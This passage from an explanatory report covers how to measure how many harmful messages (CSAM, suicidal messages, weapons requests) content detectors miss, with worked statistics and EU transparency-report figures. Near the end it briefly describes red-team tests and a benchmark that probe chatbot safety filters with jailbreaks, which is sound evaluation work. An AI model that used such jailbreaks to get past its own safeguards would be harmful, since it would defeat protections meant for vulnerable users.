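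Weapons requests and suicidal messages have no equivalent custodian. A hospital or crisis charity could hold a small collection of messages from people who agreed to this use, though they might differ from those who didn't.

### Looking for misses in unflagged traffic

A company can look for misses directly by having reviewers read a random sample of the messages the detector didn't flag. In principle, this is the most convincing method, because the sample doesn't depend on what an earlier detector could recognise. But misses are rare, so they are difficult to find this way.

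Suppose 5,000 of 10 million messages are suicidal and the detector catches 4,500. The 500 it misses make up about one in 20,000 unflagged messages. A team that read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged messages would probably find none of the 500.

Sampling by score makes the search more efficient. The reviewers read a larger share of the messages that scored just below the threshold, then weight each miss by the number of messages it represents. Say 400 of the 500 misses are among the 50,000 highest-scoring unflagged messages:

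| Unflagged messages | Number read | Misses the team would expect to find | Messages each represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 with the highest scores | 5,000 | 40 | 10 |
| About 9.94 million others | 5,000 | 0.05 | About 1,990 |

The first group gives an accurate estimate of 400 misses. In the second group, the reviewers would almost certainly find nothing, and the company would estimate recall at 4,500 out of 4,900, or 92%. But by the rule of three, the second group could contain almost 6,000 misses, so the true recall could be as low as 41%. If the reviewers found one miss, it would count as about 1,990 and reduce the estimate to 65%.

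Weighting therefore works well for near-misses but badly for messages that the detector confidently treats as harmless. A coded message unlike anything in the training data is likely to be in the second group. The company can sample more heavily from other suspicious groups, such as conversations that users reported or messages containing unfamiliar slang, but it also has to sample some of everything else.

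Random review is nearly hopeless for CSAM. According to the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), Microsoft identified 0.00027% of the items it processed as CSAM, about one in 370,000. Even if Microsoft's systems missed as much as they found, a reviewer would have to view roughly 370,000 private images and videos to find one that they missed.

Reviewing unflagged messages also invades the privacy of people the company has no reason to suspect. EU rules call for immediate deletion when a scan finds nothing suspicious, so a messaging provider probably couldn't have staff read random private messages under them. Where the law does allow random review, a company could limit it to users who have agreed, but people in serious trouble may be less willing to agree.

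### User reports and second detectors

When users report harmful messages that the detector passed, they reveal some of its blind spots without random review. The share of reported items that the detector had already flagged is also a rough measure of recall for the kinds of harm people report.

But offenders who exchange abuse images don't report one another, and no other user sees when someone asks a chatbot about a pathogen or confides suicidal thoughts to it. A rise in reports may mean the detector is getting worse, or that the company has made its report button easier to find.

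A second detector can provide more systematic evidence. Reviewers check which of the items flagged by detectors A and B are harmful, and the developer estimates A's recall as the share of B's confirmed items that A also flagged. If B finds 50 harmful items and A caught 30 of them, A's estimated recall is 60%. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from the overlap between two rounds of trapping.

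The method assumes that the detectors' misses are independent. If both tend to miss the same difficult items, it overestimates recall. The overestimate can be measured in Kireev and colleagues' test of child detectors, because its labels revealed the true total. The language model that read captions found 45.9% of the images with children, and 34.7% of the images with children were found by both the language model and Amazon's age estimator. Without the labels, the method would have estimated Amazon's recall at 76% (34.7 / 45.9), about 12 percentage points too high.

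One of those systems used pictures and the other used captions. Two CSAM classifiers trained on NCMEC's images would probably share more blind spots, so a developer should look for a second detector that uses different evidence, such as file names or an account's behaviour. Items on which the detectors disagree are also good candidates for human review, even when the resulting recall estimate is unreliable.

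### Testing only on what detectors found

An evaluation set built entirely from earlier flags is the most misleading kind, and also the easiest to collect, because reviewers have already labelled the items. Suppose the old detector caught 60 of 100 harmful messages, and those 60 become the evaluation set. A new detector catches 50 of them, along with 30 of the 40 that the old one missed. It catches 80 harmful messages in total, 20 more than the old detector, but it scores lower on the evaluation set because the old detector caught every message in it.

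| | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Measured recall, on the 60 earlier flags | 100% | 83% |
| True recall, on all 100 messages | 60% | 80% |

The company would reject a better detector. It could also accept one that copies the old detector's answers and so misses the same harms. Adding more flags from the same system to the test set wouldn't help, because they would leave out the same kinds of cases and only make the wrong result look more precise.

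Trends in the number of flags are just as ambiguous. The share of items that Microsoft identified as CSAM stayed the same from 2023 to 2024. The amount of abuse and recall may both have stayed the same, or recall may have fallen while abuse became more common. Over the same period, Meta's count of abusive items involving EU users dropped from 3.6 million to 1.5 million. NCMEC attributes part of a worldwide fall in reports to messaging services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped scanning. This reduces detections even if the detector works as well as before.

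Developers can reduce the problem by keeping a separate stream of cases that no detector found. These might come from user reports, police investigations, families or outside researchers. Such cases have gaps too, but requiring a new detector to do well on both streams makes the test much harder to pass.

### Synthetic tests checked against real cases

A developer can keep a synthetic evaluation set after the real examples are deleted and test every new version of the detector on it. The set is most useful for warning that the detector may have become worse. If one version catches 950 of 1,000 generated messages and the next catches 800, something has probably gone wrong.

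The 95% is weak evidence of recall on real messages, which tend to be less typical than generated ones. So before the deletion, the developer should run several versions of the detector on both the synthetic set and the real one. If the versions that do better on real messages also do better on synthetic ones, the synthetic set is useful for choosing between them. If the rankings differ, the synthetic set may be measuring how well a detector recognises the generator's style.

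That relationship can change later, particularly if the developer trains on text from the same generator that wrote the test. The developer can check for this with a few new real cases each year. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the synthetic messages but only 5 of 10 new real ones. A detector with a true recall of 95% would catch so few less than once in 10,000 tests, so the developer would know the synthetic figure was wrong. But if the detector caught 9 of 10, its true recall could still be as low as 60%.

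### Error rates reported in the EU

Public error rates for CSAM scanning come mainly from the annual reports that EU law requires of providers that scan private messages. These reports must include false positives for each technology, but they don't have to include misses. The 2026 regulation keeps the requirement, and the first reports are due around the end of January 2027.

The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2023)797* (2023) covers reports from Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and X for 2021 and 2022. No company gave separate error rates for its technologies. Most measured errors by the number of decisions they reversed after users appealed, which the Commission noted isn't necessarily the same as the number of false positives.

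The share of false alarms can be very different from the reversal rate. In the second half of 2021, LinkedIn's reviewers checked 75 files from the EU that might have been CSAM and confirmed 31. The other 44, or 59%, were false alarms. LinkedIn's reversal rate for the same period was 0%, because nobody appealed. The reversal rate also depends on the denominator. In 2021, Meta reversed 207 decisions, which was 4.2% of the appeals but only 0.06% of the accounts it had acted against.

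In November 2024, a rule in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024) required providers to use a standard form. They didn't use it for their 2024 reports, arguing that it had arrived too near the end of the reporting period. The Commission's 2025 report therefore has the same problem as its first, with figures that measure different things:

| Provider | Error ratio, 2023 | Error ratio, 2024 | What it measures |
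|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Hash matches that reviewers rejected |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | Appeals that succeeded |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items restored, as a share of those it acted on |
| Microsoft | None | None | Too little data to calculate |
| Yubo, a social app | 20% | 13% | Grooming flags on which moderators took no action |

Yubo's high figures don't show that it has the worst detector, because it was classifying new material and conversations, which is much harder than matching known images, and it counted every flag that moderators didn't act on. Google also used classifiers, but its figure covers only hash matching. None of the ratios measures a classifier for new abuse images alone.

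Even Google's apparent improvement may be chance. Its reviewers rejected 18 of 1,576 matches in 2023 and 10 of 1,834 in 2024. If the underlying rate hadn't changed, a difference that large would still occur about one time in 20.

Both Commission reports also repeat Thorn's May 2021 statement that its classifier could operate at 99% precision, which the Commission equates with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Both figures can be true only if at least 9% of the items checked are CSAM. If CSAM were one item in 370,000, a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean a precision below 0.3%. A platform therefore can't use the Commission's 99% to predict how many false alarms it will get.

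Google told the Commission that it monitors recall as well as precision, but neither the Commission's 2023 report nor its 2025 report contains a recall figure from any provider. Both times, the Commission judged the data insufficient to say definitively whether the scanning was proportionate, though it saw no sign that it wasn't. A requirement to publish recall would help only if it also specified the test, because a company could otherwise report 100% recall on material it had already flagged.

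### Independent benchmarks

An independent benchmark would let outsiders compare detectors on the same items. Kale and colleagues point out that no public benchmark exists for CSAM. Brazil's police collection comes closest, but the published scores aren't strictly comparable and don't cover the commercial classifiers that platforms use.

For weapons requests, the most detailed recent results are still from Anthropic's tests of its own system. Cunningham and colleagues checked whether any attack could get the system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. That doesn't measure recall, and outsiders can't use it to compare one company's detector with another's.

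In July 2025, researchers at the French nonprofit CeSIA published BELLS, a broader independent benchmark of commercial filters for chatbots. It covers 11 categories of harm, with harmful questions asked both directly and through jailbreaks. Some specialised filters caught almost none of the direct questions, and asking a general language model whether a question was harmful worked much better. The filters have probably changed since then. The benchmark's questions were also written for testing, so its scores have the same limitation as those of other synthetic tests.

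Independent work on self-harm has mostly tested how chatbots respond. In a study published in August 2025, RAND researchers asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, and compared the answers with clinicians' ratings of the risk. The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of parental alerts couldn't distinguish a missed message from a delayed alert. Neither study measured a detector's recall on real messages at a known false positive rate.
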